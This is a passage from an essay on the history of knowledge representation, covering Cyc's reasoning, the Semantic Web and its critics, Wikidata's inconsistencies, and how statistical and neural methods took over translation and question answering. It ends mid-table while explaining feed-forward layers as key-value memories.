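One of Cyc's reasoners handles relations that carry over from link to link, such as location. To decide whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover would have to go from Austin to Texas, from Texas to the United States, and so on. Cyc instead computes all the pairs in advance and looks up the answer. A chain of seven places has six direct links but 21 pairs, so this takes more memory, and the pairs need updating when a link changes. Other reasoners are much narrower. One applies the quadratic formula,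 and another balances chemical equations.

Given a problem, Cyc runs the most efficient of its reasoners that can make progress. It then does the same with what remains, until it has an answer or runs out of time. It interrupts any reasoner that exceeds its own time estimate. Lenat and Marcus report that this often produces hundred-step arguments within seconds.

Cyc's last resort used to be a general theorem prover that could in principle work on anything written in CycL. Lenat noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, over decades. In about 2013 his team quietly turned it off. He wrote that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

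That suggests the prover had contributed almost nothing, at least within the time limits. But it also leaves Cyc dependent on shortcuts that somebody thought to write. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, the team showed its chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided such a laborious route. The team often turned the answer into a new reasoner. This is much like the interviewing that made expert systems expensive, except that the team was now collecting ways to reason as well as facts.

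### Birds that don't fly

Common sense also needs rules with exceptions. Suppose that a knowledge base contains "Birds fly", "Penguins are birds" and "Penguins do not fly", and that Pingu is a penguin. If "Birds fly" means that every bird flies, the knowledge base implies that Pingu both flies and does not fly. In classical logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, so more information about penguins can't remove the contradiction.

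Cyc treats nearly all its assertions as true by default. It gathers the arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. An argument about penguins beats one about birds because it is more specific. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. Lenat and Marcus mention that teachers are typically sedentary, gym teachers are not, and a particular gym teacher may be. In another of their examples, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. They suppose that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc prefers the conclusion that Fred speaks Basque. But Spanish is by far the more common home language in Vitoria, so preferring the more specific rule would replace a correct conclusion with a wrong one.

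Defaults make incomplete reasoning more dangerous. An ordinary prover that runs out of time can return "unknown". But if Cyc runs out of time after finding that Pingu is a bird and before finding that he is a penguin, it has an argument that he flies and none against it, so it can wrongly answer that he flies. To be sure that a default applies, the engine would have to establish that no exception follows from the knowledge base, and no program can always do that in first-order logic.

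At first, Cyc's developers gave each assertion a numerical certainty factor. According to Lenat, nobody really knew that a rule was 0.99982 certain, but people adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Since any two numbers can be compared, each choice also ranked the rule against every other rule in the system, including rules its author had never seen. This became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team kept numbers only where statistics were available, and otherwise wrote assertions such as "A is less likely than B".

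This is easier to maintain, but it doesn't measure how uncertainty grows over a chain of reasoning. If each of a hundred steps holds 99% of the time, and the exceptions are independent, all hundred hold only about 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can lead to errors.

### One contradiction is enough

Exceptions are one source of contradictions, and fiction is another. According to *Star Wars* there are Jedi, and in the real world there are none. If both statements are in the same knowledge base, classical logic can prove anything at all, in two lines:

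1. There are Jedi, or the moon is made of cheese. (This follows from "There are Jedi", because "A or B" is true whenever A is.)
2. The moon is made of cheese. (This follows from line 1 and "There are no Jedi".)

Any other claim could take the place of the claim about cheese. Many provers can run into the same trouble without following these particular steps, because they answer a question by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. Lenat and Marcus illustrate the method by asking whether a parent who sees a daughter take her first step is smiling. The engine assumes the parent is not smiling, combines this with rules such as "People love their children", reaches a contradiction, and concludes that the parent is smiling. If the knowledge base already contained a contradiction, the same method could answer yes to any question.

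Microtheories, which are named contexts, keep such statements apart. Cyc can contain assertions about several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and an assertion in its real-world context that there are no Jedi. By 2023 it had about 10,000 of these contexts, and they can inherit assertions from one another. The context for Canadian professional hockey, for example, inherits from the contexts for hockey and Canadian sports. Microtheories also speed up reasoning, since an assertion in the context for 2023 doesn't have to repeat the date.

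The separation can't be total, because useful arguments often draw on several contexts. If P holds in one context and "P implies Q" holds in another, Cyc needs further rules to decide where Q holds. When an ontologist adds an assertion, a tool flags existing knowledge that seems to contradict it, and the ontologist can put the two in different contexts. But a contradiction may emerge only after many steps of inference, and no program can prove in general that a set of first-order statements is consistent.

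### How much slow reasoning mattered

Lenat and Marcus find it understandable that almost all AI researchers abandoned or trivialized symbolic reasoning, because it is laborious and needs so many rules. They also concede that Cyc is often too slow, and certainly slower than a chatbot. Slow inference probably did discourage people, but it is less convincing as the main cause of the decline. A faster engine wouldn't have enabled Cyc to read, and people would still have had to write and check its assertions.

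Faster computers helped restricted languages much more than expressive ones. A machine that is 1,000 times faster can handle a problem about 32 times larger if the work grows as n², but only about ten more items if it grows as 2ⁿ. Designers of restricted languages had limited what people could write in order to make reasoning faster. Cyc's developers let people write almost anything, but the resulting system is much more complicated and can miss conclusions.

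How much an expressive language hinders an audit depends on whether Cyc finds an argument. When it does, it produces a complete trace, with the source of every fact and rule, and an auditor can check each step. When it doesn't, the auditor can't tell from the assertions alone whether the conclusion doesn't follow, no reasoner covers it, or Cyc ran out of time.

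## Sharing knowledge: the Semantic Web and the knowledge graphs that stayed in use

Cyc's ontologists worked for one company, so they could agree on what a word meant. Under the Semantic Web plan, organisations that might never consult one another would each publish their own facts in their own terms, and software would combine the facts.

*The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) introduced the plan to readers of *Scientific American* with a story. Pete and Lucy's mother needs a course of physical therapy, and they will have to drive her to the sessions. Lucy's software agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated therapists within 20 miles who are covered by their mother's insurance, and compares the free appointments with the family's schedules. Pete dislikes the first plan because of the rush-hour traffic, so his agent finds a closer clinic.

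Agents can only do this if they can tell what each site's terms mean. In another of the article's examples, a shop hires clowns to deliver balloons to customers on their birthdays. The shop's database lists billing addresses, many of which are post office boxes, so some clowns go to post offices instead of customers' homes. The remedy was to give every concept its own web identifier (a URI, of which ordinary web addresses are the most common kind), with one for mailing addresses and another for street addresses. Relations would have identifiers too, so anyone could create a new relation by publishing its definition.

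Publishers would use these identifiers to write their facts as RDF triples. Ontologies would connect the terms, for example by stating that one site's "zip code" is equivalent to another's "postal code", and would contain rules for inference engines to apply. W3C standardised its ontology language, OWL, in 2004 and a query language, SPARQL, in 2008. A simple SPARQL query is a set of triples with blanks, and the answers are the values that fill them.

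Berners-Lee and colleagues also planned ways for users to check information they doubted. If a service reported that an acquaintance of yours was in Johannesburg and this surprised you, your computer could request a proof and check it. Digital signatures would confirm who had made a statement. Nobody would be in charge of the whole system, because they thought central control was stifling. They argued that the web had grown so fast because its design allowed broken links instead of requiring total consistency.

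### One request, two sites

Suppose that Lucy's agent is looking for a clinic that offers physical therapy and that her mother's insurance, Plan P, covers. The clinic's website and the insurer's website each publish one relevant triple:

1. (Hartman clinic, offers, physiotherapy)
2. (provider 4471, covered by, Plan P)

The agent asks for any x such that (x, offers, physical therapy) and (x, covered by, Plan P). Nothing fits. The agent also needs two statements that connect the sites' terms:

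3. (physiotherapy, equivalent to, physical therapy)
4. (provider 4471, same as, Hartman clinic)

With all four, an inference engine can put the Hartman clinic in place of x. The request can fail at any of these points:

| What has to hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Both sites publish triples | The clinic has nobody to do it, or nothing to gain |
| Both servers respond | One is down, or its owner has closed it |
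| The terms match | Nobody has published statement 3 |
| The names match | Nobody has published statement 4, or it names the wrong clinic |
| The triples are true | The clinic left Plan P last month |
| The triples are complete | The insurer forgot to list the clinic |

Unreliable servers alone were a serious obstacle. Verborgh and Vander Sande's *The Semantic Web identity crisis* puts the downtime of public SPARQL services at 1.5 days a month, or about 5% of the time. If outages are independent, a request that needs two such services works about 90% of the time, and one that needs ten works about 60% of the time. Lucy's request could easily need ten. *Software Agents*, the diagram that accompanied the 2001 article, adds a paid service that finds providers and sends its own agents to insurers' lists and clinics' sites, and the agents consult ontologies at every step.

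Missing triples cause a different problem. Under OWL's open-world assumption, a program can't treat a statement as false just because it can't find or prove it. This is sensible on the web, where no site lists everything, but it means that Lucy's agent can't conclude that a clinic is outside the plan because the insurer doesn't list it. In the 2001 story, the insurer's list leaves out the clinic that Pete's agent chose, and the agent assures him that it has verified the coverage "by other means". Pete later asks it to explain, but readers never learn what those means were.

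### Liars, librarians and broken servers

The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow attacked this kind of plan in the year it appeared. In *Metacrap*, Doctorow (2001) argued that publishers would not supply reliable metadata, or data about data. Sellers compete for attention, so they have a reason to lie, and many other people don't bother to add metadata. He predicted that at least one in any ten music files downloaded from Napster would lack a title, artist or track name, although adding them took one click. Even people with money at stake make mistakes. He found nine eBay listings for "Plam Pilots", a misspelling that hid the sellers' Palm Pilots from most buyers. He also doubted that competitors would agree on a vocabulary. A maker of environmentally friendly washing machines would put energy consumption at the top of the hierarchy, while a maker of flashy ones would start with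 colour.

Hogan, in *The Semantic Web: Two Decades On*, argues both for and against each of ten such criticisms. On unreliable publishers, he cites earlier work in which he and others found 301,000 logical inconsistencies in 4 million RDF documents from the web. About 294,000 involved datatypes, such as a value that doesn't fit its declared type. Another 7,000 or so involved things assigned to two classes that exclude each other. These errors look more like carelessness than lying, but a consistency check would miss a lie that contradicts nothing else in the data. For example, the Hartman clinic's triples can be consistent even if it falsely claims to accept Plan P.

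Hogan replies that programs can estimate which sources to trust, partly by analysing links. Doctorow had already accepted a similar idea, as he thought Google's use of links worked because people weren't creating them to get their own documents found. So the two largely agree that a program should judge publishers by what others do, not only by how the publishers describe themselves.

Clay Shirky, who wrote about the social effects of the internet, objected to the categories. *Ontology is Overrated* (Shirky, 2005) argued that formal classification works for a small, stable domain with clear edges, expert cataloguers and an authority that can settle disputes. Its examples were the periodic table and the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. The web had none of these advantages. Categories can also go out of date. A librarian who filed a book about Dresden under "East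 Germany" was predicting that the country would last, and it did not. Merging categories also loses information. On the blogging site LiveJournal, some people listed "movies" as an interest and others "cinema", and Shirky suspected that the two groups would not want to be put together.

He expected search engines and free-form tags to do better than categories. Yahoo had hired a professional ontologist to organise its web directory, which listed booksellers under Business and literature under Humanities. Google let people type what they wanted and then worked out the connections. When Google also offered a directory, hardly anyone used it.

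The reply in Hogan's debate is that the Semantic Web benefits from agreement but doesn't require it everywhere. In a crawl of 1,014 RDF datasets, 69% used FOAF, a vocabulary for describing people, and 56% used Dublin Core, which covers things like a document's title and author. Publishers did agree, then, but on simple matters. Richer ontologies have trouble with exceptions. If one states that all mayors are people, a program will infer that Bosco, a dog elected mayor of Sunol, California, is a person.

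Verborgh and Vander Sande, who work in the field, had a more practical complaint. Researchers solved what they considered the hard 80% of a problem and dismissed the other 20% as engineering. On the open web, that 20% might take most of the effort and raise research questions of its own. Query engines that did well on clean data at a university had to handle invalid files, vocabularies that had disappeared, and servers that each needed a differently written query. Verborgh and Vander Sande also complained that publishers had produced plenty of data but few applications used it. Many publishers gave up. Hogan cites an estimate that 29% of 427 public SPARQL services had gone offline by 2013.

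In May 2019 Hogan put the ten criticisms to the Semantic Web mailing list and received 113 responses, 78 of them from people who claimed strong expertise. Sixty thought the 2001 vision was completely or mostly unrealised, and nobody thought it was completely realised. The table shows whether they agreed that six of the criticisms applied to the Semantic Web at the time, and leaves out neutral answers.

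| Criticism | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks usable tools | 83 | 15 |
| It offers too few incentives | 74 | 20 |
| It depends too much on reliable publishers | 62 | 26 |
| It depends too much on agreement about ontologies | 44 | 47 |
| It will not scale | 25 | 50 |
| Machine learning will make it redundant | 17 | 73 |

Most of these people had committed their careers to the Semantic Web, so their agreement with its critics carries more weight than their disagreement. They were evenly split on whether it required people to agree on too much, which was close to Shirky's objection. They were much surer that the tools were bad and that publishers had little to gain. Their confidence about machine learning looks less justified now, because language models can read a clinic's ordinary web page, which removes one of the main reasons for writing a second version for machines.

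### When two names are not the same thing

Shirky did think that people could merge collections if they did so item by item. The Library of Congress could add his books to its own without accepting his categories, because each edition has an ISBN. He expected web addresses to identify everything else in the same way. But publishers get ISBNs from a coordinated system, whereas anyone can create a new web address for a thing that already has one. Scherp and colleagues describe a service that returned more than 100 identifiers for the pop group ABBA.

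OWL's remedy is the relation owl:sameAs, which states that two identifiers stand for one thing. An inference engine then treats everything true of one as true of the other. This is useful if the BBC has ABBA's airplay and MusicBrainz, a music database, has the names of its members. With a wrong link, the same rule does damage. The German National Library, for instance, had to link its authors to entries in DBpedia, and the former chancellor Helmut Kohl has a namesake who also wrote books. Suppose that somebody confuses the two:

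1. (author 17, wrote, a book on beekeeping)
2. (Helmut Kohl, held office, Chancellor of Germany)
3. (author 17, same as, Helmut Kohl)

The engine now derives that the chancellor wrote about bees and that the beekeeper governed Germany. Both original facts are correct, so checking them one by one won't reveal the mistake. Equality also passes along chains. If one group of m identifiers correctly refers to the chancellor and another group of n correctly refers to the beekeeper, a single wrong link between the groups creates

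$$m \times n$$

false equalities. With 100 identifiers in one group and 50 in the other, that is 5,000. Deleting the link isn't always enough to repair the damage, because some databases compute such conclusions in advance and store them. They have to find and remove those as well.

Two people who share a name are clearly different people, but it is harder to decide whether a city is the same as its local government, or a film the same as its restored version. The answer may depend on what somebody wants to know, whereas owl:sameAs means that two things are identical for every purpose. *When owl:sameAs isn't the Same*, a 2010 paper by Harry Halpin and colleagues, is about this problem. Verborgh and Vander Sande warn that programs can't rely on publishers to have used the relation consistently. Scherp and colleagues may provide an accidental example. They give two BBC addresses for ABBA, but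 one is in the site's programmes section and may stand for a broadcast about the band.

Wikidata avoids much of this by giving each thing one central entry, where editors can list its identifiers in other databases. Wikidata covers more than ten thousand kinds of external identifier. Editors still make wrong matches, but they can correct them in one place. This is more centralised than the system described in the 2001 article.

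### Markup that paid for itself

When Hogan asked survey respondents for success stories, they named schema.org most often. Bing, Google and Yahoo launched this shared vocabulary in 2011, and the Russian search engine Yandex joined later. It has terms for things such as products, recipes and events. If a site marks up a recipe with its cooking time and rating, search results may display them, which attracts more clicks.

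This gave publishers the incentive that had been missing. A 2014 crawl found schema.org markup on more than 700,000 websites. Many sites write it in JSON-LD, a form of RDF that looks familiar to web developers. *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* reports that JSON-LD was on 26.5% of surveyed websites in September 2019 and on most of them by August 2026, so machine learning has not made the markup disappear so far.

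Schema.org also avoids most of the steps where Lucy's request could fail. The search companies choose the terms, so nobody has to match two vocabularies. A recipe's cooking time is useful even if nobody has linked the recipe to any other site. Publishers who want clicks still have a reason to exaggerate, as Doctorow feared, but a search engine can compare the markup with the visible page and ignore the markup if the two don't match.

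Google's Knowledge Graph is more centralised still. Google built it partly on Freebase, a public database that volunteers edited and that Google bought in 2010. Freebase was large but had big gaps. In their 2014 paper on Knowledge Vault, a project to extract facts automatically, Xin Luna Dong and other Google researchers reported that 71% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth and 75% had no recorded nationality. These gaps matter little in a search engine, which can leave a missing birthplace out of the box beside the results, but a program that used the data to count people born in each country would get a badly wrong answer.

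Freebase, the open database behind Google's Knowledge Graph, depended on Google's willingness to run it. Google shut it down in 2016, and volunteers moved some of its contents to Wikidata. Google kept the Knowledge Graph because it needed the graph for search.

### Ten million contradictions in Wikidata

Wikidata seems to fail most of Shirky's conditions for classification to work. It covers almost everything, amateurs do much of the editing, and no authority settles what belongs where, so if he was right, its categories should be a mess.

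*Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) reports many cases in which Wikidata classes that should have no members in common do. Wikidata's editors had declared 7,027 pairs of classes disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. In August 2024, 51 of these pairs had a subclass that belonged to both classes. Together, these pairs had 86,042 subclass violations and 9,951,333 violations by individual items. The same item can violate several pairs, so the total of about 10 million is not a count of wrong items.

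Most of the violations come from a much smaller number of mistakes. If "bow" falls under two disjoint kinds of weapon, all 26 of its subclasses do too, and correcting "bow" will probably fix them. Doğan and Patel-Schneider therefore searched for the most general class in each cluster and found 14,480 of these "culprits", 10,656 of which came from one entry, "gene". Editors had used it both for a sequence of bases, which is information, and for the physical molecule. As a result, thousands of genes were classified as both abstract entities and concrete objects.

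Doğan and Patel-Schneider argue that the two meanings of "gene" need separate items. As a quick fix, though, they propose removing the links that make "gene" abstract. This would eliminate nearly three quarters of the culprits, but it would also leave the information sense of "gene" without a place in the hierarchy. A fix like this can remove a contradiction from the report without anyone working out what the editors meant.

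Some violations occur because the rule itself is wrong. For example, one statement divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, with no overlap, so a seaplane violated it. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (2024) reports that several humans were listed as instances of themselves in June 2024. It also puts the number of classes at anywhere from 115,000 to 17 million, depending on how one counts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) also confirmed classification errors and overly general links in the domains it examined.

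These problems persist. In May 2026, the class "film" had several nearly redundant parents, including "visual work", "audiovisual work" and "video work", and one of the top-level classes above it was "condition". *WiCleanData* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses language models to clean up the hierarchy, then simplifies the rules about which types of thing can fill each relation, and removes facts that break them. This makes the database consistent, but it may also remove some true statements, because a fact can break a type rule when the rule itself is wrong, as with the seaplane.

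Wikidata remains useful because most people don't depend on its most general classes. Wikipedia uses Wikidata to supply facts for its information boxes and links between its language editions, and neither use requires anyone to decide whether a gene is abstract. Separate programs can use Wikidata's disjointness statements to list violations, and volunteers decide what to do about them, but Wikidata itself doesn't run an inference engine over those statements. Errors in the hierarchy therefore tend to cause trouble only when somebody reasons with it, as an auditor would by asking for every concrete object in Wikidata.

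### Where detailed ontologies survived

Biologists and doctors kept using the more demanding kind of ontology. The Gene Ontology, which began in 1998, describes what gene products do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they act. Its shared terms let research groups that study flies, mice and yeast compare their results. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for medical records with roots in the 1960s, contains more than 350,000 concepts. Its editors define them in a formal logic, so a program that searches for patients with pneumonia can also find those whose records mention only a specific type.

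According to Hogan, Lassila and Hendler, biomedicine now has hundreds of interoperable ontologies, which support clinical trials, diagnosis and drug discovery. Biomedicine is much closer than the web to the conditions Shirky considered favourable. Its experts have professional reasons to agree, and organisations pay people to keep the terms up to date. SNOMED CT's member countries pay fees, and the US National Institutes of Health have long funded the Gene Ontology.

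The surviving projects have some conditions in common, though not to the same degree:

| Project | Who pays | What it covers | Who maintains the terms | What an error can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| schema.org | Search companies, and sites that add markup | Common subjects of web pages | Search companies and contributors | A site loses its richer search result |
| Google's Knowledge Graph | Google | Named things that people search for | Google | Users see a false fact |
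| Wikidata | Wikimedia's donors | Almost anything | Volunteers | Wikipedia repeats a false fact |
| SNOMED CT | Member countries | Clinical medicine | Professional editors | A search misses a patient |

In each case, people fund the work, maintain the vocabulary, and notice at least some of the errors. Most of these projects are also limited to a narrow range of subjects or a simple kind of statement. Wikidata is the exception in covering a wide range of subjects, and its simple facts have held up better than its general hierarchy.

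These conditions probably matter, but they don't guarantee success. Freebase had a rich owner and a working vocabulary, and it still closed. Cyc had funding and professional ontologists for decades, but it had no limit on what it had to cover and, outside particular contracts, no public task that would expose its mistakes.

### Trying again in 2025

More than 50 researchers met at a 2025 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to discuss a new shared knowledge resource in the spirit of Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting proposal. James Hendler, who co-wrote the 2001 article, and Denny Vrandečić, a founder of Wikidata, both signed it.

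They want a public collection of knowledge that people can examine and verify, with the source and context recorded for each piece. It could contain ontologies, rules, models of cause and effect, or even unambiguous English. The collection would work like Hugging Face, a website where developers share neural networks that others can start using with a few lines of code. An engineer could install a module of knowledge about, say, time or physical devices as easily as any other software package. To avoid Cyc's isolation, the collection would have a permissive open-source licence, and a nonprofit foundation would create or manage it.

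Chaudhri and colleagues argue that existing resources leave a gap. Wikidata and Google's Knowledge Graph mostly record relations between particular things. ConceptNet, a knowledge graph about everyday concepts, can record that a knife is used for cutting, but its triples are awkward or too limited for general-purpose knowledge. Language models contain a great deal of knowledge, but without formal guarantees. Robots that plan household tasks need knowledge about the everyday world, which each project currently builds for itself.

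Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. One is that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic because people learn rules. This is out of date, because current models can solve much harder mathematical problems and can run a program when they need an exact sum. Chaudhri and colleagues also acknowledge that programs now do well on the Winograd schema challenge, the pronoun test that Lenat liked to cite, without the explicit common sense it was meant to require. The case for the new resource is therefore stronger when somebody has to check an answer than when a system only has to produce one.

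The plan directly addresses several earlier failures. It would organise knowledge around tasks, which should make it easier to judge whether a module is any good, and it proposes trustworthy support for language models as a first use. But its scope has no clear limit, and combining two modules is much harder than installing them. "The bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol" use different senses of "contains", and two modules might each define only one. Chaudhri and colleagues list translation between formal languages as an unsolved problem. They would rather build shared infrastructure than debate the ideal representation, which is understandable after decades of such debates. But databases can exchange data without agreeing on what it means, as the two in the 2001 article did when the clowns went to the wrong addresses.

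### The agents arrive from elsewhere

Hogan, Lassila and Hendler revisited the example of Pete and Lucy in 2026. They argue that the 2001 goal was right and that software agents are now within reach, although mainstream AI researchers are leading their development. Hendler and Lassila helped write the original article, so they are hardly neutral. Still, all three concede that building such agents purely from explicit knowledge now looks too optimistic. They consider it just as optimistic to trust a purely neural agent with important health care decisions, and expect the best agents to combine explicit knowledge with neural models.

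Hogan, Lassila and Hendler report that AI developers have taken up ontologies and graphs again to make generative models more reliable and easier to explain. Every Samsung Galaxy S25 also uses a rule engine called RDFox to maintain a knowledge graph about its owner. The technology is in use, but the three researchers give no measurements of whether a company's agents make fewer mistakes with an ontology than without one.

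Ontologies are likely to work better inside a company than across the web, because a company can decide what counts as a "customer", pay somebody to maintain the definition and require every department to use it. Two unrelated companies have no shared authority that can do this.

A language model would also handle Lucy's request differently. It can treat physiotherapy as physical therapy without statement 3, and it can read the clinic's website even if nobody has published a triple. It may also be able to match the clinic to provider 4471 by comparing names and street addresses. But it can't find out that the clinic left Plan P last month if that information is on neither site, and a clinic can publish false claims in prose as easily as in RDF. If the model matches the wrong clinic, there may also be no statement 4 for Pete to find and delete.

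## Why learned representations took over

Lenat ended a 1995 article on Cyc by asking how far people would get with something simpler that lacked everyday common sense. "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically," he wrote, in a passage that Chaudhri and colleagues quote. He guessed that most applications would draw on several sources, including Cyc and neural networks. Chaudhri and colleagues don't consider the question conclusively settled, but they acknowledge great progress on many of the uses Lenat had planned for Cyc, such as machine translation, grammar correction and speech understanding. They credit this progress to neural networks, software agents and knowledge graphs, none of which contains a large store of hand-written common sense.

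### Translation

For much of the 1980s, researchers hoped to translate through a designed intermediate language. One program would turn an English sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, and another would turn that representation into French. This approach requires fewer programs when there are many languages. Translating directly between nine languages takes 9 × 8 = 72 programs, one for each direction, but translating through an intermediate language takes only 18, two per language.

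The intermediate language has to make every distinction that any of the nine languages makes. French has two verbs for "know", *savoir* for facts and *connaître* for people and places, so the designers need two concepts. A program that reads English then has to choose between them whenever "know" appears, even if the target language also has only one word for both. Some projects added knowledge bases about the world to help with these choices.

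*The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014) dates the turning point to the end of the 1980s, when a group at IBM published results from Candide, a system with no rules of grammar or meaning. Candide used a large collection of translated texts to estimate how likely each French word was to correspond to each English word, and how likely each English sentence was to occur.

Candide did not win immediately. In January 1994 the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) compared research systems with systems already in regular use. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, report scores from 0 to 1 for how well readers could answer questions about a translated text, how fluent it was, and how much of the original information it kept:

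| System | Languages | Type | Comprehension | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPANAM | Spanish to English | In regular use | 0.798 | 0.520 | 0.719 |
| Pangloss | Spanish to English | Research, knowledge-based | 0.570 | 0.176 | 0.377 |
| XLT | French to English | In regular use | 0.851 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| Candide | French to English | Research, statistical | 0.781 | 0.524 | 0.638 |

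Pangloss came last among the Spanish systems on all three measures. The comparison was a little unfair, because Pangloss was designed to have a person help with ambiguous words, and these scores cover only fully automatic output. Candide, the statistical system, did better but still scored below XLT. The winners were products that their developers had improved over years of use. So in 1994 hand-built systems could still beat statistical ones, as long as they were less ambitious than Pangloss.

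The statistical systems then improved faster. Hutchins attributes their dominance after 2000 to large collections of text, free software for the basic steps, and widely accepted ways of scoring the results. Researchers also no longer needed to know the languages well. In 2009, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, described a typical system as mostly a huge table of memorised phrases and their likely translations. Developers added a general rule only if it worked better than memorising, as rules for dates and numbers did.

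An engineer could still open a phrase table, find a bad translation and delete it. Neural networks, which Google began using in its translation service in 2016, have no such table. That year, Google researchers trained a single network to translate from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish, and found that it could also translate from Portuguese to Spanish without any training examples of that pair. The network had evidently learned some kind of intermediate representation that worked across languages. The projects of the 1980s had also aimed for such a representation, but one that people could read.

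Machine translations now often beat professional human ones. WMT, an annual research conference, compares translation systems with human translators. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that the human version ranked first for five of six language pairs in the 2022 and 2023 data, but for none of the three pairs in the 2024 data. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used deliberately harder texts in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, and human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model. Even the best systems had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

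### Quiz questions and pronouns

IBM's Watson beat the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson used knowledge graphs and ontologies, but most of its answers came from text. David Ferrucci, who led the project, and his colleagues wrote in 2010 that Watson could answer fewer than 2% of clues by looking them up in a database. For the rest, it searched encyclopedias, news articles and other documents for possible answers, often finding hundreds. More than 50 programs then scored these candidates, and Watson combined the scores using weights it had learned from old clues.

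Structured knowledge was more useful for checking candidates. One of IBM's examples was a clue about which country shares Chile's longest land border. A plain text search favoured Bolivia, because newspapers had written so much about its border dispute with Chile. Geographical data helped Watson reach the correct answer, Argentina. In this design, an explicit fact was one piece of evidence among many, and a learned formula set its weight.

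Later systems could also answer questions without documents. In 2020 Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer at Google reported that a language model answering from its weights alone could compete with systems that looked things up. Many products have since brought search back because it supplies recent information and links that users can check. But they mostly search ordinary web pages, which leaves knowledge graphs in much the same supporting role they had in Watson. Ferrucci nevertheless signed the 2025 proposal for a new public knowledge resource.

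Pronoun puzzles were supposed to be harder to solve without explicit knowledge. Hector Levesque, who had worked with Brachman on the trade-off between expressive languages and fast reasoning, proposed them as a test in 2011 and named them after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In a typical puzzle, a program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and must decide what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "big" is replaced with "small". Since the two sentences are otherwise identical, Levesque expected that a program would have to know something about containers to get both right.

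In a 2016 contest, the best program solved 58% of a set of similar pronoun problems. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, also at Google, replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and used language models to calculate which sentence was more probable. This simple method solved nearly 64% of Levesque's puzzles, and by 2019 larger models with additional training had passed 90%. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who had both expected the test to require more than this, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Researchers now treat the original puzzles as solved. A high score is also no longer informative, because the puzzles have been on the web for so long that a new model may have seen them in training.

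Davis, Marcus and their co-authors didn't conclude that the programs had common sense. That position is reasonable, but it means the programs could solve the puzzles using whatever they had learned about trophies, without the written assertions about sizes and containers that Lenat thought necessary.

### What prediction rewards

During training, a language model's penalty for each piece of text is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Raising p from 25% to 50% lowers the penalty from about 1.39 to 0.69. Anything that helps the model predict better lowers the penalty, whether it is a spelling rule, the fact that Curie came from Warsaw, or the tone of a letter that is about to ask for a refund. Nobody has to name these regularities or place them in a hierarchy, whereas an ontologist has to notice each one before writing it down. There are a great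 many to notice. Halevy and colleagues mention an informal grammar of English that runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete.

The mathematics of training also explains how networks handle similar things. Take a single layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. When the layer gets a training example x₁ wrong, the algorithm adds a correction to the weights, and the effect on the output for any other input x is

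$$\text{change in output} = (x_1 \cdot x)\, e_1$$

where e₁ is the correction for the first example and the dot product measures how similar the two inputs are. If the similarity is 1, the new input gets the whole correction. If it is 0.9, it gets 90% of it, and if it is 0, it gets none. A network that learns something from a sentence about physiotherapy therefore applies most of it to physical therapy, without a triple stating that the two are equivalent.

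The same process can spread mistakes. Marie Curie's daughter Irène was also a chemist and a Nobel laureate, but she was born in Paris. If the network represents the two women similarly, a correction that makes "Warsaw" more likely for Marie also makes it more likely for Irène. Training on texts about Irène counteracts this, and more data can separate the two representations. In Wikidata, an editor would separate the women by giving them different identifiers.

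After training on many examples, the layer's output is

$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_t (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t$$

where W₀ is the table of weights before training. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this relationship to describe any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of correcting weights, as a function of its training examples. In principle, every example's contribution is in the sum. But a network stores only the total, W, and many different sets of examples could have produced the same total, just as 12 could be 5 + 7 or 4 + 8. This is one reason why nobody can read the source of a fact off the weights.

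### A layer as a key-value memory

Researchers have nevertheless found some structure in the weights. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, note that the feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of the weights. They write such a layer as

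$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

where f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is a key, which responds to some pattern in the input, and the matching row of V is a value, which makes certain next words more likely.

This made-up layer has three memories, and its input for "Marie Curie was born in" is x = (2, 1). The table shows the values as scores for words. In a real network, the values would be longer lists of numbers, which researchers can convert into such scores.

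| Memory responds to | Key | Strength | "radium" | "Warsaw" | "London" |
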